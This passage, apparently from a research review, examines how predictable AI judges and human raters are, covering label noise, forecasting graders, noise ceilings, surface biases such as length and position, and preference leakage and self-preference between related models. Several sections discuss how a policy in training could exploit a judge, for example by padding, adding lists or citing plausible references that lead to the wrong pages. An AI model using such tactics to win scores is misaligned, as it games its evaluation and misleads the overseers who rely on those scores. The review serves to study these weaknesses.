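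Irreducible error measures how predictable an evaluator is, as well as how consistent. It is the error that remains for a forecaster who knows the evaluator's general rule and the three ratings but nothing else about the review. Among 75,859 human reviews for the 2026 conference, the median overall score was about 0.8 points away from what the reviewers' collective rule implied. Kitch and Shah estimate that about 16% of accept-or-reject decisions would have changed if every reviewer had applied that rule.

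### Noise in the datasets that train reward models

In RLHF, human inconsistency matters only if it changes what the reward model learns. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite earlier studies in which human agreement was 73% to 76%. They added noise to four public preference datasets by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Reward models kept most of their accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were swapped.

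With 30% of the labels swapped, a reward model based on Llama 2 7B kept 93% of its best accuracy on UltraFeedback, a dataset that AI models both wrote and ranked, but 79% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF also lost confidence faster as more labels were swapped. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with.

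This does not show that human labels are always noisier than AI labels. On a dataset from the LMSYS chatbot arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, the same reward model kept 95% of its accuracy, slightly more than on UltraFeedback. The paired answers in HH-RLHF are also more alike than those in UltraFeedback, which makes the better one harder for humans and AI alike to identify.

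The added noise mostly made the reward models less certain and did not reverse their preferences. As more labels were swapped, the probability they gave to the better answer moved towards 50%. This matches the theory that random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. Disagreement among human raters therefore does little to stop a policy from exploiting their average preferences.

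### Forecasting an AI judge

In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models to predict the grade a judge would give their answers before they wrote them. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, marked each answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions came from five datasets covering medical diagnosis, factual trivia, competition mathematics, scientific programming and undergraduate exams. The aim was to let a small model pass a question to a larger one when it predicts a bad grade.

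Without any preparation, the large models often predicted their grades fairly well, especially those trained to reason before they answer. The small models did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Ashley and colleagues tried two ways of helping them. One was a "report card" that showed a model its most common grade on each dataset, and the other was fine-tuning on past grades.

The effects of both methods varied widely between models. The report card raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B by an average of 55 percentage points, and fine-tuning raised it by 52. For Llama 3.1 8B, the report card made no difference on average and fine-tuning added 7 points. MobileLLM 0.9B, the smallest model, became 10 points less accurate with the report card and slightly less accurate with fine-tuning.

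The largest gains required very little knowledge of the judge. On competition mathematics, the report card raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy in predicting the judge's grades by 91 points, from at most 9% to at least 91%. The judge probably gave nearly all of the model's answers the same grade, and once the report card showed which one, the model could predict that grade every time. A model given the information that it cannot solve such problems could predict the verdict of any competent grader, human or AI.

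The study therefore combines knowing how the judge grades with knowing one's own limits, and these two abilities matter differently in training. Its forecasters saw only the question, whereas a policy that aims for high scores could predict how the judge would grade a particular answer, which is closer to what exploiting the judge requires. A policy in training also receives far more feedback than the single most common grade for each dataset.

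Llama 3.3 70B was both the judge and one of the eleven forecasters. On factual trivia, the report card raised its accuracy by 67 percentage points, so without it the model could have predicted at most a third of its own verdicts, no better than guessing among three grades. Sharing the judge's weights was not enough to predict its verdicts from the question alone. Ashley and colleagues did not test whether the models could predict human graders, so the study cannot show whether AI judges are easier to predict than humans.

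### Forecasting people

Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers and used a sample of about 5,000 to test how well models could predict them. Their simplest model scores both answers on nine qualities, such as coherence and grammar, multiplies each difference by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It predicted the human preference in 68.3% of test cases. GPT-4o, which read both answers and chose one, reached 69.4%. Telling it the nine qualities raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

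A short formula can thus predict these preferences about as well as a large model can. The formula gives the most weight to coherence and completeness, but it relies on language models to score both. Many of the preferences are also inferred from votes. About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and the underlying dataset counts a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another comment but got a higher score. Paid raters who follow written instructions may be easier or harder to predict than a crowd of voters.

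Models predict people's verdicts better when they are trained on verdicts from those people. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on scientists' ratings and tested whether it could tell which of two items a scientist had rated higher. In biology, it was right 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. The best publicly available reward model scored between 49% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%, so general information about human preferences helped little. This weakens the argument that a model trained on enough human writing can already predict what its raters want, at least when the raters are specialists.

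Individual raters are even harder to predict. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, studied 32 trained annotators who compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also answer "neutral". They gave a language model up to eight of an annotator's earlier verdicts, in some versions with the annotator's spoken explanations, and asked it to predict that person's next verdicts. Their recommended version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their explanations, was right 58.1% of the time on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the same model without examples and 33% for guessing.

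Some of this improvement came from learning about the particular person. Averaged over all versions of the method, predictions were 2.8 points more accurate on harmlessness and 4.4 points more accurate on helpfulness when the examples came from the annotator being predicted rather than from other annotators. But the average version did not significantly outperform always predicting each person's most common verdict. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, it predicted their verdict only about 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. Annotators who often answered "neutral" or disagreed with the majority were the hardest to predict.

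This weakness may not matter much for training, since a policy only has to predict the average rater. The method's predictions were most accurate for the annotators closest to the majority.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a harder kind of human judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers compared research proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time.

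With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 10 points either way, so the model may be only slightly better than chance. Even the top of that range is below the 77% estimated for researchers. One reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might raise the model's score, but it might also change the human verdicts the model is scored against.

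### The noise ceiling

A forecaster that knows exactly what the average rater prefers will still get many single verdicts wrong, because individual raters depart from the average. The best score that such a forecaster could achieve is called the noise ceiling. Suppose each rater chooses the generally preferred answer with probability $c$, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability $A = c^2 + (1-c)^2$, and solving for $c$ gives

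$$c = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If two raters agree 73% of the time, as in one of the studies that Shen and colleagues cite, a model can correctly predict one rater's verdict at most about 84% of the time. This assumes that all pairs of responses are equally hard to judge, and the maximum is lower if some are harder than others.

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and an AI judge compared the same pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, perhaps because it follows the average expert more closely than a typical expert does. Given how often the experts agreed, no forecaster could match an individual expert more than 70% of the time, so the judge was close to the maximum. However, there were only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement rate runs from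 54% to 80%.

A similar calculation changes the picture of the two consistency studies. The best AI judge in each had almost the same correlation with the human average, 0.33 for GPT-5.5 on legal analyses and 0.34 for Qwen on GPT-2's answers. The law students agreed so little beyond chance that the average of three students is itself an unreliable measure. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of

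$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

and the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect is the square root of that, about 0.48. GPT-5.5 achieved roughly two-thirds of the maximum. Tiwari's nine raters agreed so closely that the maximum there is nearly 1, and Qwen achieved only a third of it. Part of the weak match that Raina and colleagues found therefore reflects noise in the human ratings, while Tiwari's judges really were measuring something different from what people measured.

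Noise cannot explain Fable 5's result on *TASTE*, since researchers could predict the same verdicts 77% of the time. The gap also remained after the discussion stage and the confidence filter, which were meant to remove noise. For the other forecasts of people, the highest achievable accuracy is unknown, because Jahan and colleagues cannot measure how often the same voters would repeat their votes, and He and colleagues did not retest their annotators. The accuracies of 56% to 69% in those forecasts could therefore reflect either a good or a poor model of the average rater.

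A better approach is to compare an AI judge with a panel's combined verdict and then measure how well individual reviewers match the same panel. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) does this for 70 research proposals. But it measures how much the judge agrees with people, which doesn't establish how predictable the judge is, because a forecaster can predict an evaluator's verdicts without agreeing with them.

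None of these studies has the same model forecast both an AI judge and a group of people on the same answers. A fair test would show the forecaster each finished answer, along with equal numbers of past verdicts from the judge and from the people. The judge and the people would both score every answer at least twice, so that researchers could estimate a noise ceiling for each. The forecaster would predict the average human score as well as single verdicts. The answers would also need a gold standard, because an evaluator that is usually right can be easy to forecast for that reason alone.

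## Length, position and other surface biases of AI judges, compared with people's

A surface bias is a preference for a visible feature of an answer, such as length or layout, beyond what that feature adds to the answer's quality. Surface biases matter mainly because a model in training can exploit them, since adding words or bullet points is usually easier than improving its reasoning. They also make verdicts easier to predict. But people have preferences about length and layout too, so a bias in an AI judge does not by itself make the judge easier to predict or exploit than a person.

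### How researchers isolate a bias

A judge that usually picks the longer answer may be doing so because that answer is better, not because it is longer. One way to separate the two explanations is to change a single feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o exaggerate one feature of each answer at a time, for example by making it longer. GPT-4o then shortened the longer version, and the researchers compared the two rewrites so that any other traces of its rewriting would be in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

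Another method leaves the answers alone and changes something around them, such as their order. A judge may also change its verdict by chance, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract the changes that would happen anyway:

$$E = CR - RR$$

$CR$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge receives an identical prompt again, and $RR$ is the share that stay the same when the prompt changes. If a judge repeats 97% of its verdicts on identical prompts but keeps only 90% when the answers swap places, the change in order accounts for the 7-point drop.

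Regression works on answers as they come. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied pairs of answers to scientific questions. In simplified form, they modelled the chance that answer A beats answer B as

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \beta_1\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + \beta_2\,\Delta_{\text{citations}} + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each $\beta$ is the weight of that feature when the others are equal. This method avoids artificial edits but can't rule out the influence of unmeasured features. Hou and colleagues took 12,249 comparisons by researchers from the SciArena dataset and 169 by PhD-level annotators from ResearchQA.

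The table compares people and AI scorers on the same answers, including some from *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue. For edited pairs, the figure is how often the evaluator chose the version with more of the feature, so 50% means no preference. The other figures are in percentage points, and 0 means no preference. Those from Hou and colleagues show how much an answer's chance of winning changes when the feature increases by one standard deviation.

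| Feature | People | AI scorers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (edited pairs) | 33.7% | 60.1% (reward models) | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Structure, such as lists (edited pairs) | 89.5% | 89.5% (reward models) | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Jargon (edited pairs) | 20.9% | 47.5% (reward models) | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Agreement with the user (edited pairs) | about 50% | about 75–85% (AI judges) | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
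| Length (SciArena) | −1.2, not significant | 0.0 to +11.1 | Hou and colleagues |
| Length (ResearchQA) | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2 for three of four judges | Hou and colleagues |
| Diverse citations (SciArena) | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | Hou and colleagues |
| Diverse citations (ResearchQA) | +11.7 | +7.8 and +8.8 for two of four judges | Hou and colleagues |
| Length (spoken dialogue) | +12.9 | +17.3 | *MTalk-Bench* |
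| First position (spoken dialogue) | −1.8 | +4.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | *MTalk-Bench* |

### Length

Early AI judges favoured long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews studies, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in which GPT-4 preferred longer answers when quality was comparable, and even when the longer answers were wrong. Reward models had learned the same bias.

In the edited pairs, people usually preferred the shorter version, while reward models usually scored the longer one higher. Training a model against those scores would therefore push it towards padding that readers dislike. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), whose choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

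On ResearchQA, however, people's preference for longer answers was about twice as strong as any AI judge's. But every pair in that small dataset compares the same two models, so the apparent preference for length may partly be a preference for one model's answers.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared several AI judges with human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them by about 2 points less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The earlier padding example used a made-up figure of 95%.

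Newer models do not all prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired answers with padded versions, and complete answers with truncated ones. On a scale where 0 means no preference, three judges favoured the padded answers, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude slightly disfavoured them, at −0.12. All four picked the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that favoured padding could detect missing content. Some reward models favour concise answers instead. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an AllenAI reward model identified the correct solution to a maths problem 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose.

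The lowest estimates come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, the benchmark researchers used to document these biases in 2023. For every judge, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011. This is suspiciously low, since even a judge that assessed only completeness would probably favour longer answers somewhat. GPT-4o-mini showed a large length preference in *PRIMEAPE* but had a correlation of only 0.010 here. The result suggests that length has little overall influence on verdicts on this benchmark, but it does not show that padding an answer would fail to improve its chances.

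### Position

Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which swapping two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. In their own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first and second answers almost equally often, while the small Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Yet Qwen was among the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95 out of 1. So a judge can be highly consistent when given the same prompt again and still depend heavily on the order of the answers.

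Lukassen and colleagues reran a set of bias tests from 2024 on five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the answers hardly changed these judges' verdicts.

Order still matters in harder or more subjective comparisons. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. Opus 4.6 was among the models with the most visible position bias, and when a model was right in only one order, the original usually came first. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could find the flaw, but whether it used it to choose depended on the order. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertising, and on average 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the answers were swapped.

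These results are compatible with the low figures on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues measured the net preference for one position, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first in some pairs and whichever comes second in others can score zero. Order probably also matters most when two answers are close in quality. Lukassen and colleagues found that most of their tests mainly flipped verdicts that a model was unsure of, but they could show this only for typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

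The direction of the bias can also change with the task, so knowing that a judge has a position bias is not enough to predict its verdicts on a new task. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries for which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. Haiku picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. But in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the same model chose between two baby names and picked the first 82% of the time.

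Position bias makes comparisons less reliable, but it is much harder for a policy to exploit than a preference for length, because the policy does not control where its answer appears. Developers can also average the verdicts from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, and the bias does not arise when a judge scores one answer at a time.

### Formatting, jargon, vagueness and tone

People and reward models each chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time. Some of this preference may be justified, since lists are often easier to read. If it is a bias, a policy could exploit it just as well under human raters as under reward models.

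The pattern was different for jargon, which people disliked but which had almost no effect on the reward models' choices. A policy trained on these models would therefore gain little by adding jargon or by avoiding it. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. They would have disagreed on about 49% if the two sets of choices had been unrelated, so the models' choices on these pairs were no guide to people's.

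The reward models may have picked this up from their training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with other qualities that people value, such as expertise. A reward model that learns to credit the jargon itself will favor it even when the answers differ in nothing else, which its raters do not do. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated with winning the comparison at +0.36 for the reward models but −0.12 for people.

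Reward models also chose vague answers, which touch on many points without detail, about 61% of the time. They again disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Because the questions required expertise, Bharadwaj and colleagues provided the human judgments on vagueness themselves. They knew what the study was testing, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

Emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as 2026 AI judges, so developers may be tempted to use them for training. But they were also more biased than those judges, so some biases could return if developers switch to them.

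### Citations

Hou and colleagues measured citation diversity by entropy, which is high when an answer draws evenly on many sources and low when it keeps citing the same few. On SciArena, people and all four AI judges preferred diverse citations, but the judges' preference was three to four times as strong. On ResearchQA, the estimated preference was stronger for people than for the judges, though the human estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

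People also preferred fewer citations overall. One judge, Skywork, penalised extra citations far more than people did (−12.8 points against −3.5), while two other judges had no significant preference.

People and AI judges differed most clearly over citations. On ResearchQA, people penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, but the judges had no significant reaction. The human annotators could open the cited sources, whereas the judges saw only the text. When Hou and colleagues replaced publication years with random wrong ones, every judge's preference for the answer fell, and it fell more than when they used impossible future years. Attaching the wrong web address to each title lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. This suggests that a policy could score well with such a judge by giving varied, plausible-looking references that lead to the wrong pages. However, Lukassen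 and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human as well as AI judges.

### Biases that nobody chose to test

Most of these studies look for biases that researchers already suspected, but Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) searched for unknown ones in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained a small network to find recurring differences. A language model then described each difference in words, and 18 of the 32 descriptions passed when the team checked them against further examples.

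GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on roughly 70% of about 27,700 general comparisons. All three favoured answers built around concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and uncertainty. On legal and academic advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the difference in preferences is systematic, and reversing GPT-5.1's verdicts would predict the users' votes about 70% of the time.

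In the legal forum, users favoured self-directed steps such as lawsuits and surveillance technology, while GPT-5.1 preferred more cautious advice. Users also gave high ratings to automated posts that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured these posts. On academic questions, users preferred short, informal replies and GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. The low agreement shows that GPT-5.1 is a poor substitute for these users. It doesn't show which of them is wrong, because Reddit votes are an imperfect measure of quality and the cautious legal advice may well be better.

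### The biases of human raters

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that a gap between people and an AI judge can reflect a human bias as easily as an AI one. It recommends correcting judges relative to human preferences if the aim is to match people. This is reasonable for building a substitute for human raters, but it also copies the raters' mistakes.

People may be more biased than AI judges toward answers that agree with their own views. In the test reported in the table, people chose the more agreeable answer only about half the time, but the answers were agreeing with someone else. The opinions came from questions that the researchers had generated, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People may react quite differently when they rate replies to their own questions, because they then have a personal stake and an AI judge has no comparable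 one.

The raters in that test also showed little sign of a shared opinion. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. The average was 74%, about the same as the 75% expected from three people tossing coins. The AI judges leaned the same way in most pairs.

Raters may also reward a confident tone. Wedgwood and colleagues found a preference for flexibility and uncertainty, which suggests the opposite, but that preference concerns what an answer recommends more than how sure it sounds.

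### How far the prompt changes the bias

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answers supplied. The prompt hardly affected accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but it did affect leniency, the share of a judge's errors that let a wrong answer pass. Leniency was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. A judge that makes 21 errors in 600 would therefore pass about 17 wrong answers with the minimal prompt and 11 with the long one.

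On 124 questions where nearly all the judges agreed, leniency ranged from 0% for three OpenAI models to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judges averaged at most about a dozen errors each on these questions, so extreme percentages are less surprising. But Gemini was also lenient on the rest of the test, possibly because a related model had written the answers.

The scoring scale also affects an AI judge's scores. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the range of numbers that GPT-5-mini could use, then converted all scores to a 0-to-100 scale. 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0-to-5 scale. The change affected tasks that relied on judgement more than tasks with a checkable answer.

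Some biases appear in scores but not in comparisons. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges and reward models the same content in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average scores differed by about half a point between languages, and were higher for languages such as Hindi and Hebrew than for English or French. Comparisons within one language hide this bias because both answers get the bonus. A policy could exploit it only by switching languages.

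Blumer and colleagues asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or fictional cities, where neither option was right, and worded each choice in 50 ways. The models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, and most favoured names that begin with a vowel. Wording could strengthen or suppress these preferences. When asked which name it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly picked the one that came first alphabetically. Other wordings had unexplained effects. The newer Gemini 3 Flash was more consistent across wordings, and for numbers and names its choices varied no more than chance would produce.

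Instructions do not reliably remove a bias. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence telling their judges not to let length influence them, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

### Predicting a judge whose prompt is hidden

A policy in training may never see its judge's instructions, but if they stay the same throughout the run, it can learn from the scores alone. Wedgwood and colleagues provide some evidence that past verdicts are enough to forecast a judge's choices. They trained a network on judges' verdicts using numerical representations of the questions and answers, without the judging prompt. Given one pair of answers where the judge had chosen A and another where it had chosen B, the network gave A a higher probability in the first pair 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

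The hidden prompt is a bigger obstacle for a policy that tries to predict a grader's preferences before receiving any feedback. It would have to rely on preferences that hold across prompts, such as the one for larger numbers. Knowing which model is judging would probably help it more than knowing the prompt's wording. On the 47 most ambiguous answers in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, changing the level of detail in the prompt altered 17.5% of verdicts, while changing the judging model altered 36.5%.

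### Larger, or only more uniform?

Noise pulls average preferences towards 50%, so an AI judge with the same tastes as people but less noise would look more biased than they do. Comparing several features helps to distinguish lower noise from stronger bias, because noise should weaken all of a rater's preferences by a similar proportion.

On SciArena, Hou and colleagues also found that unique content, meaning material the other answer lacks, raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 points among people and by 9.2 to 18.0 points among the judges. The effect of diverse citations was 0.42 times that of unique content among people, and 0.34 to 0.77 times among the judges. Relative to unique content, then, people care about diverse citations roughly as much as the judges do, and the judges mostly apply the preference more uniformly. This comparison is rough because the human estimates are imprecise.

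Length does not fit the same explanation. Three of the four judges gave it between 0.52 and 0.90 times the weight of unique content, while people gave it no clear weight. In the edited pairs, people chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. Noise cannot explain this difference either, because it can move a preference towards 50% but not past it. People had a stronger preference on jargon than the reward models, which were nearly neutral.

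AI judges therefore have some biases that people lack, rather than just applying human biases more consistently. But their biases are not larger than people's on every feature, and a model that relies on bullet points could please human raters just as well. Most of the direct comparisons with people involve AI judges from 2024 and 2025. The 2026 judges whose verdicts change little when answers are reordered were tested without a human comparison group, so it is still unclear whether the newest judges' remaining biases are larger than people's.

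## What a model gains from sharing its training with the judge

A policy and its AI judge often have a lot in common before training starts. The judge described in *DeepSeek-V4* shares all its weights with the policy, and other developers pick both models from the same product line. Human raters share nothing with a policy except the human writing that every language model learns from. If shared training helps a policy anticipate its evaluator, it mostly helps policies with AI judges.

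### Four kinds of overlap

A judge has the most in common with the policy when both are the same model. Whatever leads the model to write a certain kind of answer may also lead it to score that kind of answer highly. The policy could also, in principle, predict a verdict by running the judge's computation itself. The two become less alike as training changes the policy's weights, unless the developer updates the judge too.

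A policy may also have learned from text the judge wrote, since developers often fine-tune a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model picks up the larger one's style and layout, and perhaps some of the preferences behind them, without seeing any of its verdicts.

Models in the same family, such as successive GPT models, tend to have similar designs and training data. They are likely to share knowledge gaps, so when the policy gives a wrong answer because of such a gap, the judge may score it as correct.

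Finally, nearly all language models learn from the same public web text. This is the weakest connection between a model and its judge, but a developer can't remove it by using a judge from another company. The web also contains research on how AI judges go wrong, which the model being trained might use.

Any of these overlaps could help a policy in two ways. Its ordinary answers may already suit the judge, or it may be able to predict the judge's verdict on a particular answer. Most of the evidence is about the judge favouring the policy's answers, and much less is about prediction.

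### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much AI judges favour models trained on the judges' own text. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. These three "students" differed only in their teacher, and the starting model had no earlier instruction training that might have exposed it to another one. The researchers then compared the students in pairs on two sets of chatbot questions, using each pair's two teachers as judges.

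For students $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

$W_{ii}$ is student $i$'s win rate when its own teacher judges, and $\bar{W}_i$ is the average of that and its win rate when the other teacher judges. The score is a relative gap in win rates. If the students are equally good and each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than 50%. The score measures only how far the two judges differ, so if two teachers had identical preferences it would be zero, even if both strongly favoured text like their own.

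For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% over the two sets of questions. If the two students were evenly matched, each teacher would give its own student about 62% of the wins. The score was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B, produced the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% for the same three pairs. Every large score involves Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences.

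Li and colleagues then loosened the connection between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

| How the writer of the training data is related to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score hardly fell when the judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model, but it fell sharply when a different model from the same family was the judge. The judges from the same series were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and those from a different series were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The older two were also weaker judges, so noisier verdicts may explain part of the drop seen with them.

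The judges did not seem to favour their students by recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. The students' writing did differ depending on the teacher, since a small classifier trained for the task could identify which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini model as a judge, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 17.5%. It fell to 9.0% when the answers were rewritten to remove their style, and to 9.8% when their formatting was removed. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

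The score was much lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers wrote nothing and the students learned only from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers. This version is closer to RLAIF, where the policy learns from verdicts. The lower score suggests that imitating a judge's writing brings a model closer to the judge's preferences than learning from its choices does. But the comparison covers only one training recipe, and a long reinforcement learning run could bring the policy much closer.

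These results show that judges favour related models, but not that those models can predict the judge's verdicts, because nobody asked the student models to do so. A model may produce answers that a judge prefers without being able to predict what score a particular answer will get.

### Self-preference and real quality

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model may choose its own answers on merit. If a model's answers are better than a weak rival's 90% of the time, an impartial judge should pick them 90% of the time.

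Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to account for quality. Leaving out some minor terms, their regression is

$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + \beta h + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{relative's answer}]$$

$h$ is the average human score, and each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. $\delta$ measures how strict or lenient the judge is in general, and $\beta$ measures how closely it follows the human scores. In the researchers' illustration, $\delta = 0$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. If two answers each have an average human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

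Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another, and three trained raters scored every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of models from the same family, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small, around 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so this is enough to change which of two strong models ranks higher. The regression also counts some other biases as self-preference. If a judge writes long answers and scores long answers higher than people do, the regression will attribute the extra score to authorship.

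Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a different objection. A judge that gets a question wrong may be unable to recognize a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. They therefore took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

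On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more often. On general chatbot questions, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 points of that remained after subtracting how often it chose other models' inferior answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

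The self-preference that remained was larger in larger models. Among Qwen 2.5 judges on the chatbot questions, it was at or slightly below zero for models of up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. Three other AI models had decided which answers were better, so the study would have missed any errors they shared with the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used the same approach, warns that more capable models might have provided a more reliable gold standard.

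Correcting for this matters a great deal when judges rank competing models, but less when a judge is used to train a policy. A policy can exploit a judge that passes wrong answers because it cannot solve the problem, whether or not the judge would also pass those answers from an unrelated model. If the judge and the policy are the same model, the judge is unreliable on the same questions where the policy gains most from having wrong answers accepted.

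Tests of newer judges have also found self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how a panel of outside judges ranks it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect, and telling the judges which model had written each answer changed it only slightly. As with preference leakage, the judges seem to respond to the text rather than to its author's name.

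### Familiar text

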